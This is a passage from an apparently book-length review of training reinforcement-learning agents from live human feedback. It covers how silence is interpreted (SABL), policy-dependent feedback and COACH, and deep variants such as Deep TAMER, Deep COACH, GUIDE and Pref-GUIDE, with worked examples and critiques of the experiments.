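People were better teachers than the program, which surprised the researchers. The program criticised any move that departed from a single winning strategy, whereas people accepted several good ones. The result therefore reflects the weakness of the simulated teacher as much as the skill of the volunteers. Every learner eventually mastered both boards, so the labels sped up learning but did not raise the final score.

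These results show that people's labels are good enough for policy shaping to work, but not how well it works in live training. The volunteers judged recordings, so they didn't have to react quickly and never saw a learner respond to their labels.

### What silence means

Cederborg's volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence, as the basic version of TAMER does, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting silence as a "right" or "wrong" label. Counting it as "right" improved the scores, even for people who had been told that silence would mean "wrong".

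Treating silence as approval helped the learner, but this doesn't show that people are silent when they are satisfied. The recordings came from the experimenters' own games, so most of the moves were better than random. Labelling every move "right" worked better than labelling every move "wrong", with no human judgement involved. Treating silence as approval may have helped only because it steered the learner towards moves that a competent player had made.

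The right interpretation may also differ between trainers. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so their silence is mild disapproval. A supervisor who speaks up only about mistakes is silent when things are going well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin and colleagues, 2014) introduced "strategy-aware Bayesian learning" (SABL), an algorithm that takes these habits into account. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes it more fully.

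SABL describes a trainer with three numbers. The error rate ε is the probability that she misjudges an action. The other two, μ₊ and μ₋, are the probabilities that she stays silent after an action she considers correct or incorrect. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the action is correct, and
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it is incorrect.

A trainer who misjudges 10% of actions and mainly gives rewards might have a μ₊ of 0.1 and a μ₋ of 0.9. She would then be silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence lowers the chance that it is right to 18%. Silence from a trainer who mainly punishes, with the two values swapped, raises it to 82%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right, and SABL treats explicit rewards and punishments as Advise does,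 with C equal to 1 − ε.

A designer rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance, and a wrong guess would make the learner misread every silence. A second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once explicit feedback has made the correct action clear in some situations, the program can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or incorrect actions there. In each situation it chooses the action with the largest value of

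α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences.

Here α is positive. β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent when satisfied and negative if she seems to stay silent when dissatisfied. The program alternates between estimating her habits and choosing the best actions until its choices stop changing.

### Dogs chasing rats

To test the algorithms, Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In two studies with volunteers, the researchers classified each session by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback more than half the time after correct actions and after incorrect ones:

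| Trainer's habit | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Feedback after both correct and incorrect actions | 93 |
| Mainly rewards for correct actions | 125 |
| Mainly punishments for incorrect actions | 6 |
| Little feedback of either kind | 3 |

So many trainers mainly gave rewards partly because the researchers had recruited from dog-training groups. When they ran the task with paid online workers, 85% of the sessions with a dog included both kinds of feedback. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

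In the first volunteer study, SABL learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it learned all 12 in only 17% and 19%. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot.

The treatment of silence can't explain all of this large gap, because this version of SABL ignored silence too. SABL also differed in counting only the last signal in each round, while the other two added up all of them. If a trainer rewards a wrong move three times by mistake, the averaging learner records +3 and needs three more rounds with a single punishment each before the average returns to zero, while SABL needs only one. The result supports treating feedback as discrete labels in this task, but it isn't a test against TAMER itself.

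The second study gives clearer evidence about silence, because it compared I-SABL with SABL, which ignores it. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, significantly more often than SABL, and in significantly fewer steps. The two reached 50% and 75% accuracy about equally fast, which makes sense because I-SABL first has to learn what a trainer's silence means. About three quarters of the sessions began with a trainer who mainly gave rewards, which favoured I-SABL. Interpreting silence helps less when trainers give both rewards and punishments, but experiments with simulated trainers suggest that it does little harm.

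### What the labels leave out

Advise and SABL discard the strength of a signal. Loftin and colleagues did this because they doubted that a stronger signal reliably means a better action. It might show that the trainer is more certain, or only that she is frustrated. Ignoring strength also makes it easier for her to correct a mistake.

A learner that records feedback only as "right" or "wrong" loses some information. In Pac-Man, taking a slow route and walking into a ghost can both get the label "wrong", although the first only loses a few points and the second ends the game. In one of the dog-training experiments by Ho and colleagues, people gave larger rewards for moves closer to the house. This learner can't use the size of those rewards as a hint about where the goal is.

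The algorithms also assume that feedback depends only on the behaviour the trainer wants, not on how well the learner is already doing. The people who cut their rewards over seven perfect days did not fit this assumption. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017), which introduced COACH, reports direct evidence against it.

Fading praise does little harm to Advise, because silence leaves its counts unchanged, but it could mislead SABL. Suppose the learner has inferred that the trainer in the earlier example mainly gives rewards. One reward raises the probability that an action is right from 50% to 90%. If she then falls silent because she is satisfied, two silences lower it to 30%. I-SABL might recover by revising its estimate of her habits, but only if it can still identify which actions were correct.

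Advise has more trouble with a trainer who raises her standards. If she labels a clumsy move "right" ten times while the learner is a beginner and later wants something better, she has to label it "wrong" ten times just to return the probability to 0.5.

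## Does feedback depend on how the learner already behaves?

Advise and SABL assume that feedback depends only on the behaviour the trainer wants. In 2017, MacGlashan, Ho, Loftin (one of SABL's designers) and colleagues tested whether feedback is instead *policy-dependent*, meaning that a person's response to an action changes with how the learner has been behaving.

### A dog that steps to the left

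*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) describes how people hired online trained a virtual dog on a grid two tiles high and five wide. The dog started one tile to the right of the bottom left corner and had to reach the bottom right corner as fast as possible without stepping on the two grass tiles in between. A "bad" dog walked straight through the grass. A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal, which took five moves. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass but first took an unnecessary step to the left, so it needed seven moves.

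Each person watched three runs and rated every move on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. The dog followed a script and learned nothing from the ratings. In the first two runs it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the person. In the third run every dog was alright. The researchers compared the ratings for the first move of that run, the step to the left:

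| First two runs | Mean rating of the step left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The only significant differences were between the first group and each of the others. People who had watched the dog trample the grass tended to praise the same step that the others punished. Fatigue can't easily explain this, because it should weaken feedback rather than reverse its sign.

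Still, this result comes from one step of one scripted task. The groups were probably small, with about 15 to 20 people in each, judging by the test statistics. The researchers had also told people beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which encouraged them to compare. The step is also ambiguous. After two walks through the grass, it could be the first sign that the dog was going to go round, but after two good runs it could only be a detour. Some people may have been rating what they expected the dog to do next. The experiment shows that a learner's history can change people's feedback from praise to punishment, but it provides much less evidence about the rule they follow when they adjust.

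### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The advantage is positive if an action is better than the agent's average in that state, and negative if it is worse.

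An argument in MacGlashan and colleagues' preprint shows how the sign can change. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed while it learns what to do here. The advantages are then:

| What the agent usually does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
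| Each action a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action 90% of the time, otherwise the worst | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Nearly always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The trainer gives the middle action +5 while the agent favours the worst action, and −5 once the agent favours the best. This resembles Skinner's kind of shaping, in which a dog first earns a treat for approaching the wall and later has to touch it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this pattern "policy shaping", which is unrelated to the algorithm of that name. The trainer also reduces the feedback for the best action from +10 to 0 as the agent adopts it. Professional animal trainers learn to do both deliberately.

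The dog experiment fits this account only partly. Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each move and another 10 for each tile of grass. The bad, alright and good routes then lose 23, 7 and 5 points. If people assumed that the dog would finish the route it had begun, the step to the left was a 16-point improvement for the bad dog, no change for the alright dog and a 2-point loss for the good dog. The signs are right for the bad-dog and good-dog groups. But the alright-dog group should have given ratings near 0 and instead gave the lowest of all, so they weren't only measuring improvement. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that kept making the same mistake, or were comparing the step with the ideal route.

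### Why feedback dwindles

If people reward improvement, they should praise an agent less once it stops improving. This would explain why Cobot received less feedback over time. It would also explain a result from Li and colleagues' museum study of Infinite Mario, where trainers in all four versions of the experiment gave feedback much less often later in training than at the start.

But feedback would also dwindle if trainers got tired or bored, or gave up on an agent that seemed unable to learn more, as many of the Tetris trainers did. Counting key presses can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to see how trainers respond when a well-trained agent suddenly makes a mistake. A tired trainer might ignore it, while one whose feedback follows the advantage should criticise it strongly.

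Eggers and colleagues report that in earlier work with TAMER, the tendency towards positive feedback grew as the robot improved. This is what we would expect if people simply approve of good moves, since a better robot makes more of them. If feedback matched the advantage, praise should instead disappear before criticism does, because every advantage is zero or negative once the policy is optimal. The result therefore counts against the advantage as a complete description of feedback, though feedback could still depend partly on the robot's past behaviour.

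*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) gives better evidence that people's feedback changes in a way that matters to the learner. People trained simulated dogs that learned by Q-learning. The researchers then shuffled the order of the ratings each person had given for the same move in the same state. None of the simulated learners trained on the shuffled ratings learned the intended behaviour. If people had always rated a move in a given state the same way, shuffling would have made no difference. However, the result doesn't show that the changes followed the advantage, because people could have adapted to the dog in some other way.

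Some changes in feedback may be noise. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined ratings from 50 people in three games and found that nearly identical stretches of play received very different ratings at different times. Some of these stretches came from the same run, during which the agent's skill probably changed little, so policy dependence doesn't obviously explain the difference in ratings.

In a 2026 review of the field, Bahrpeyma cites the virtual-dog experiment as having shown that trainers tend to reward improvement rather than absolute performance. The experiment's central finding, that history can affect feedback, is convincing. The more specific claim that feedback is an advantage is still a hypothesis, though it leads to a simple and useful algorithm.

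### From the policy gradient to COACH

That algorithm is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It uses a policy that gives each action a probability π(s, a), which depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ. Let ρ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from the start of a run. A theorem that Sutton and others published in 1999 gives the direction in which changing θ raises ρ fastest:

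∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to θ, and d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. An agent can't usually work out these sums, but it can estimate them from its own experience. It visits states roughly as often as d(s) requires. It also takes some actions more often than others, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this. After each action, the update is therefore

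Δθ = α Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the step size.

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) makes no difference to the average update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and multiplying each slope by the same V(s) still gives 0. The advantage can therefore replace Q. Ordinary actor-critic learners, such as the one for the artificial arm, estimate the advantage with the critic's error δ. If the trainer's signal f is already an advantage, the agent doesn't need a critic at all:

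Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

This is the COACH update. As an example, the robot in the grid has a preference number for each of its four moves, and the probability of a move is proportional to e raised to its preference. For the chosen move's preference, ∇π / π is 1 minus that move's probability. For each other move's preference, it is the negative of that move's probability. All preferences start at 0, so each move has a probability of 0.25. The robot moves up, and the trainer presses the approval key once. With a step size of 0.5, the preference for up rises by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and each of the others falls by 0.125, which raises the probability of moving up to 0.35.

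Further approvals keep raising that probability, but by less and less. Once it reaches 0.9, an approval adds only 0.05 to the preference and a disapproval subtracts only 0.05, so a firm habit can take many disapprovals to break. Silence has a value of 0 and changes nothing, which suits a trainer who stops praising behavior the robot has already learned.

### Feedback in real time

A robot may take dozens of actions while its trainer decides whether to press a button. The practical version, Real-time COACH, deals with this in two ways. It first assumes a fixed delay of d steps and applies each signal to the action from d steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades over time. At every step, the program updates the trace e and then the policy:

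e ← λe + ∇π / π for the action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

An eligibility trace lets one feedback signal reinforce a whole sequence of actions. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. At 0, feedback affects only one action, while at 0.95 its effect on an action halves for about every 14 steps since that action. TAMER also spreads feedback over several actions, but it divides a fixed amount of credit among them according to the trainer's likely reaction time.

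A trainer doesn't always want feedback to cover the same length of behaviour, so Real-time COACH can keep several traces, each linked to a different button. Wang reports that some people in a pilot study gave feedback so often that it could make learning unstable. He recommends a short trace for frequent comments and a long one for judging a longer stretch of behaviour.

### What the trainer has to get right

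MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. Feedback equal to Q would also work, and so would either one plus an amount that depends only on the state. A trainer who is generally too kind or too harsh therefore does no lasting harm to the basic update, because the added amount averages out.

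The theorem also requires the size of the feedback to be right, so an action with twice the advantage should get twice the reward on average. The trainer has to predict an action's long-term consequences, given what the agent currently does in every later state. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that she would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy exactly. In practice she has to estimate it from the actions she has seen. Their experiment tested whether the sign of feedback can depend on past behaviour, which is a much weaker condition than the theorem needs.

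The COACH algorithm also departs from the theorem, which discounts later visits to a state, by giving an update on the tenth step the same weight as one on the first. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, argue that COACH therefore behaves as if the discount factor were 1. In their example, a learner starts in the middle of five states in a row. Going right earns 10 immediately, while going left earns 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of γ, the left route is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, the left route is worth 9, less than the 10 for going right, but a learner that ignores discounting values it at 14 and goes left.

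The example is less damaging than it looks. An eligibility trace with λ = 0.5 would also value the left route at 9, because it halves the second reward's influence on the first decision. Shah and colleagues are right that λ can't replace the missing weight on later visits, but that matters only when what the agent learns from early states conflicts with what it learns from late ones. Few trainers have a particular discount factor in mind anyway, and many would be happy with a total of 14.

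E-COACH, a modified version of COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began, and doesn't let the eligibility trace decay. The E-COACH paper proves that the algorithm converges with three kinds of feedback: the programmed reward for each step, 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. The paper criticises the original COACH for all three kinds in its abstract, but accepts in its detailed analysis that the original should converge with the advantage.

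In the second proof, every correct step adds 1, and the steps never end. If reaching the goal ends the run, the 1s stop too, so the robot could learn to repeat a loop of actions with positive total feedback instead of going to the goal. The guarantee therefore suits continuing tasks better than episodic ones. The extra factor also weakens feedback given later in a run. For a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds with γ at 0.99, feedback given after 15 seconds would have about 1% of its original effect.

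### Three styles of simulated feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid eight tiles wide and five high. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. The six tiles between them were off limits, so it had to go round. A program played the trainer, using one of three styles:

- **Task feedback** was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden tile and 0 otherwise.
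- **Action feedback** also gave +1 for every move that matched the best policy.
- **Improvement feedback** was the advantage of each move, which the program calculated from the learner's actual policy.

The researchers ran each combination 99 times and measured how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
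| Action | Failed | Learned slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback that fits its assumptions. The argument for COACH is that it also handled the other two styles, although it needed a trace for one of them. Q-learning failed with action feedback because it kept collecting praise instead of finishing the task. Shah and colleagues' Q-learner didn't have this problem with similar feedback on a 10-by-10 grid, so the result may depend on details such as how the program treats the goal.

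The figures for TAMER need more caution because the researchers used a simplified rule. Ordinary TAMER changes its prediction by α(f − Ĥ), but the simplified rule changes it by αf, without subtracting the prediction. With a step size of 0.2, ten signals of +1 raise the simplified prediction from 0 to 2, and ten more raise it to 4. The ordinary prediction gets close to 1 and stays there. The simplified learner therefore added up old advantages even when they no longer described its policy, whereas ordinary TAMER would gradually replace them with new ones.

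TAMER might have struggled with advantage feedback even with its usual prediction error, as it did in a simulation by Shah and colleagues. But missing feedback, rather than the advantage, may explain some of its trouble in the earlier comparison. Wang explains that the program gave improvement feedback after only half of the moves, to imitate a trainer who doesn't respond every time. When he varied this proportion, TAMER failed to converge below 60%, while COACH performed consistently from 30% upwards.

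### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

The researchers next tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward or backward, turn left or right, or stay still. The researchers designed filters to pick out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top in the camera images. One of the researchers trained the robot using a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1.

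| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Learned with COACH | Learned with TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far and back away when it is near | Yes | Yes |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far | Yes | Yes |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Yes | Yes |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Yes | No |
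| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Yes | No |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. For the alternating task, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, then did the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went from one to the other. With TAMER, the robot forgot part of the ball training during the cylinder training and drifted off course on its way back to the ball.

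For the last task, the trainer used a technique called *lure training*. The robot had learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed the +4 button. That button had its own trace with λ at 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to fade by half, so one press could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done since the session began. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

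TAMER had no such button and assigned feedback only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a reward at the cylinder couldn't reinforce the earlier actions that led there. TAMER failed at this task because of that short window, so its failure doesn't show that the trainer's signals were advantages.

The speed is impressive for a robot learning from camera images, but the trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked. He or she deliberately varied the strength of the rewards and reduced them as the robot improved. COACH was built for this kind of feedback, but a newcomer might not give it. Knox was also an expert trainer when he taught Nexi with TAMER, but the robots and behaviours were too different to compare the training times.

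### When weak praise undoes a lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues traced TAMER's forgetting to how it handles the strength of feedback, and showed this with a simple case. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to drive forward if it could see only the cylinder. They first showed it the ball and rapidly pressed the reward button many times when it stayed still. They then taught it to drive forward with only the cylinder in view. When they brought out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

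For example, suppose the rapid presses had produced a prediction of 3 for staying still, and the prediction for driving forward was 2.4. One press gives a signal of 1, which is 2 less than predicted. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, so the praise for staying still makes the robot switch to driving forward.

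Basic TAMER ignores silence, so giving no feedback would have been safer. The problem arises when praise is weaker than before, as it will be from a trainer who rewards improvement. With COACH, any praise for staying still, however weak, makes the robot more likely to stay still.

TAMER's response is reasonable if the strength of a signal measures how good an action is, because an action that now earns 1 instead of 3 must be worse than it seemed. The problem comes from a mismatch between the algorithm and one style of training, so how often it arises depends on how many people train that way. A trainer could avoid it by always using the same strength. This failure differs from the one in the grid simulation, where the simplified rule never lowers a prediction after praise.

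### Another algorithm called COACH

In 2015, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced an unrelated method also called COACH ("COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), in which the trainer signals how to change an action rather than whether it was good. The method, described in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), suits actions that are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. The trainer sends +1 to increase the quantity, −1 to decrease it, or nothing if the action seems right.

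A correction gives only a direction, so the designer chooses a basic size for the change. The program also learns to predict the trainer's corrections in each situation, and makes larger changes where they have mostly gone the same way. Suppose a robot is driving at a speed of 0.40 and the trainer signals "faster". The basic size is 0.1, the predicted correction is 0.5, and the designer adds a constant of 0.1 to the prediction so that the robot never stops learning. The speed rises by (0.5 + 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.06, to 0.46. If the trainer later alternates between "faster" and "slower", the predictions move towards 0 and the changes become smaller.

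Both signals can be +1 or −1, but a trainer who gives corrections has to know which way the action should change. The shared name is especially confusing because both algorithms have deep neural network versions. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the corrective method, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the one by MacGlashan and colleagues.

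## Does live human feedback work with deep networks and harder tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had reduced the task to a short list of useful numbers. The Tetris agents received column heights and counts of holes, and the TurtleBot's images passed through filters designed to find a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. Those filters would not help the robot pick up a broom. A more general agent has to learn which parts of an image matter.

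An agent that works from raw pixels has far more to learn. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on the Atari game Bowling from the two latest screens, which together contain 51,200 pixels. Even a weighted sum of those pixels, with separate weights for each of the game's four actions, would have 204,800 weights. A trainer gave only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session. Deep networks that learn from a game's score compensate for their size by training on tens of millions of frames. At 20 frames a second, a person would need almost six days to watch 10 million of them.

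Researchers have responded by teaching the network to compress images before the trainer starts giving feedback, using each of her signals many times, and training a model of her feedback that can keep providing it after she stops.

### Compressing the image and replaying the feedback

Warnell and colleagues first trained an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns from images without human labels, on screens collected by letting an agent play at random. The encoder turns the 51,200 pixels into 100 numbers, and the decoder produces an approximation of the original screens from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so the 100 numbers have to preserve most of what is in the picture. The researchers then froze the encoder and fed its output to a much smaller network, which has about 2,000 adjustable numbers and predicts the trainer's signal for each action.

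An autoencoder preserves the information needed to reconstruct the image, which may not be what the task requires. It can lose a small ball and still produce a good copy of the screen. Random play may also never reach the situations that matter later. This is less of a problem in Bowling, where the whole lane is always visible.

The second remedy is a *replay buffer*, a store of past feedback. Deep TAMER assumes that a signal refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. At 20 actions a second, that covers 76 actions, each with a weight of about 0.013. Basic TAMER blends such actions into one example, but Deep TAMER treats each as a separate example and reduces the weighted error

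w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where w is the weight, h the trainer's signal and Ĥ the prediction.

The program updates the network as soon as the trainer gives feedback, so that the trainer sees an effect, and also updates it every ten steps from the buffer of stored feedback. Trainers gave feedback about every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network got about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

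Replay lets the agent learn more from each feedback signal without adding new information. It also keeps training the agent on old feedback so that, unlike in basic TAMER, a trainer who changes her mind has to outweigh all her earlier feedback.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Nine people used Deep TAMER to train agents to play Bowling. Each person first played two games, then practised training for 10 minutes and trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Every agent at least matched its trainer's score, and six of the nine beat it.

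Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which uses a simpler model, and those agents learned nothing useful from the same screens. Two standard deep learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also failed to learn from the score within 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues note that several published systems had trained for days and scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270.

Deep TAMER showed that a person can train a deep network to play Atari Bowling in 15 minutes, not counting the time spent preparing the encoder. Bowling also suits a learner that looks only one step ahead. The player positions the bowler, releases the ball and may curve it once, and the trainer sees the result within seconds. Deep TAMER added an encoder, a replay buffer and a deeper network all at once, so the comparison with the original TAMER doesn't show how much each contributed.

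### Deep COACH in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH in 2019, applying the same two remedies to COACH. The agent saw colour images of a room in Minecraft and could walk forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers trained its encoder on 10,000 images from random wandering. Whenever the trainer gave a signal, the program stored it with up to ten of the latest steps.

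Replay is a problem for COACH because its update assumes that the current policy chose the action. Deep COACH therefore multiplies each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the probability of turning left was 0.4 then and is 0.6 now, the step counts 1.5 times as much. This corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but not for feedback that depended on the agent's earlier behaviour. If feedback is an advantage, praise from the first minute means that the action was better than a beginner's usual behaviour, and the program may replay that praise after the agent has become much better.

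Deep COACH is also designed to respond quickly to feedback. A COACH learner that strongly favors one action barely changes after a single disapproval, so Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the action probabilities close together and always takes the most probable action. If three actions have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, one or two presses of the feedback button can change which one the agent takes.

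Two of the researchers did all the training. They slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes and used fewer than 100 feedback signals.

| Task | Runs per algorithm | Deep COACH | Deep TAMER | COACH with a linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a gold block | 5 | Reached it reliably after a few episodes | Reached it reliably after a few episodes | Sometimes never reached it |
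| Walk clockwise around the edge of the room | 3 | Learned to patrol, with brief lapses | Stopped often, and in some runs forgot the task for good | Showed no regular pattern |

The agents received feedback only from the trainers. The patrol would have been hard to teach with a programmed reward. If the program rewarded the agent at each corner, for example, the agent could stand in one corner and keep collecting the reward.

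Most of the feedback that Deep COACH received on the gold-block task was negative, whereas trainers in Sophie's Kitchen and the early TAMER studies mostly gave praise. The Deep COACH trainers had designed the algorithm and tuned its settings, so their success is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. For the same reason, Deep COACH's lead over Deep TAMER on the patrol task is only tentative.

### GUIDE and its fifty trainers

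Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, criticised earlier work for relying on fewer than ten trainers, who often included the designers. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm. (They call this the largest study of its kind, but the museum study of Infinite Mario had 561 trainers.)

The trainers hovered a mouse over a window, and its position gave a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. The program assumed that each rating lagged the behaviour it referred to by a fixed time, two seconds in a version of Bowling and one second in two maze games. A continuous rating removes the problem of interpreting silence, but a trainer who gets distracted and stops moving the mouse keeps giving her last rating.

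In the first maze game, Find Treasure, the agent can see only the parts of the maze it has explored. In the second, it must catch a fleeing opponent. Both give a programmed reward of 10 for success and −1 for every step. GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to this reward and trains a standard deep reinforcement learner, DDPG, with a discount factor of 0.99.

This is a form of reward shaping, which did worst of the four methods that Knox and Stone retested in TAMER+RL. The penalty for each step probably prevented the positive circuits that might be expected from the high discount factor. A rating can't exceed 1, so even constant praise only cancels the penalty. The agent therefore gains nothing by wandering in a loop, while it gains 10 points by finishing.

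While the trainer is present, a second network learns to predict her ratings from what the agent sees and does. She leaves after ten minutes, and the network provides the ratings for another ten. The program keeps one in five stretches of play out of the network's training data and uses them to test its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the maze agents on 100 new episodes every two minutes. With the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without a trainer, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was still well above DDPG's, and it was up to 40 percentage points above that of an updated version of Deep TAMER.

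The comparison with DDPG is more informative, because both learners received the same programmed reward and only one had a trainer. Deep TAMER had no programmed reward, and its trainers gave separate positive and negative signals instead of continuous ratings, so we can't conclude from its lower score that hovering is better than pressing keys, or that ratings work better as rewards than as labels.

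In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues had turned each roll into a single decision about where to start, when to curve the ball and in which direction. With so few decisions, DDPG could learn from the score almost as well as with a trainer. Much of the original game's difficulty may have come from the long series of button presses between scores.

Trainers who were good at mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together also tended to produce better agents. This is only a correlation, but it matters for any method that relies on one trainer. The researchers didn't try to compensate for differences in trainers' abilities.

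### What five seconds of ratings can tell a learner

A model of the trainer's ratings is useful only if a given rating means roughly the same thing throughout a session. *Pref-GUIDE* tested a way to handle the inconsistent ratings recorded from GUIDE's 50 trainers.

Suppose a trainer gives 0.6 to exploring and 0.2 to standing still in the first minute. By the eighth minute she expects more, and gives 0.1 to exploring and −0.3 to standing still. A network trained to predict these numbers learns that standing still early on was better than exploring later, even though she rated exploring 0.4 higher than standing still in both minutes.

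Pref-GUIDE therefore keeps only the order of ratings that are close together in time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, producing 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on this scale, it records a tie. It then moves the window along and repeats the process. From these comparisons it fits a reward model r, in which the probability that the trainer prefers stretch A to stretch B is

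e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This is the usual formula for learning from people's choices between recorded clips, but here the program inferred the choices from live ratings.

The maze agents trained for ten minutes with a person, as in GUIDE, and then for 50 minutes with a model. With the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, agents using the comparisons outperformed those using GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three games. With all 50 trainers, the comparison agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure. Comparing ratings within a short window can correct for a trainer's changing standards, but not for ratings that were poor to begin with.

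A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, deals with poor trainers by pooling people's judgments. It trains a separate model for each of the 50 trainers, has every model vote on each pair, and uses the balance of votes as the label. It did best in all three games, whether the agents came from the top 15 trainers or from all 50. In the maze games, it also beat a detailed reward that experts had written using distances and the area explored.

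However, voting by fifty people at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours of human time for one maze game, and an expert could probably write a decent reward function in less. The single-trainer version is the relevant one for someone training her own robot.

The most useful evidence about raw ratings comes from a test that dropped the five-second window and compared ratings from across the whole session. The agents did worse. If the ratings had only been noisy, comparisons over a longer period should have worked about as well, so the result supports the idea that people's standards shift as they watch. It also fits GUIDE's success during live training, because a rating can be useful for deciding what the agent should do now and still be poor data for a model that has to keep working for another 50 minutes.

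### Reading faces and brain signals

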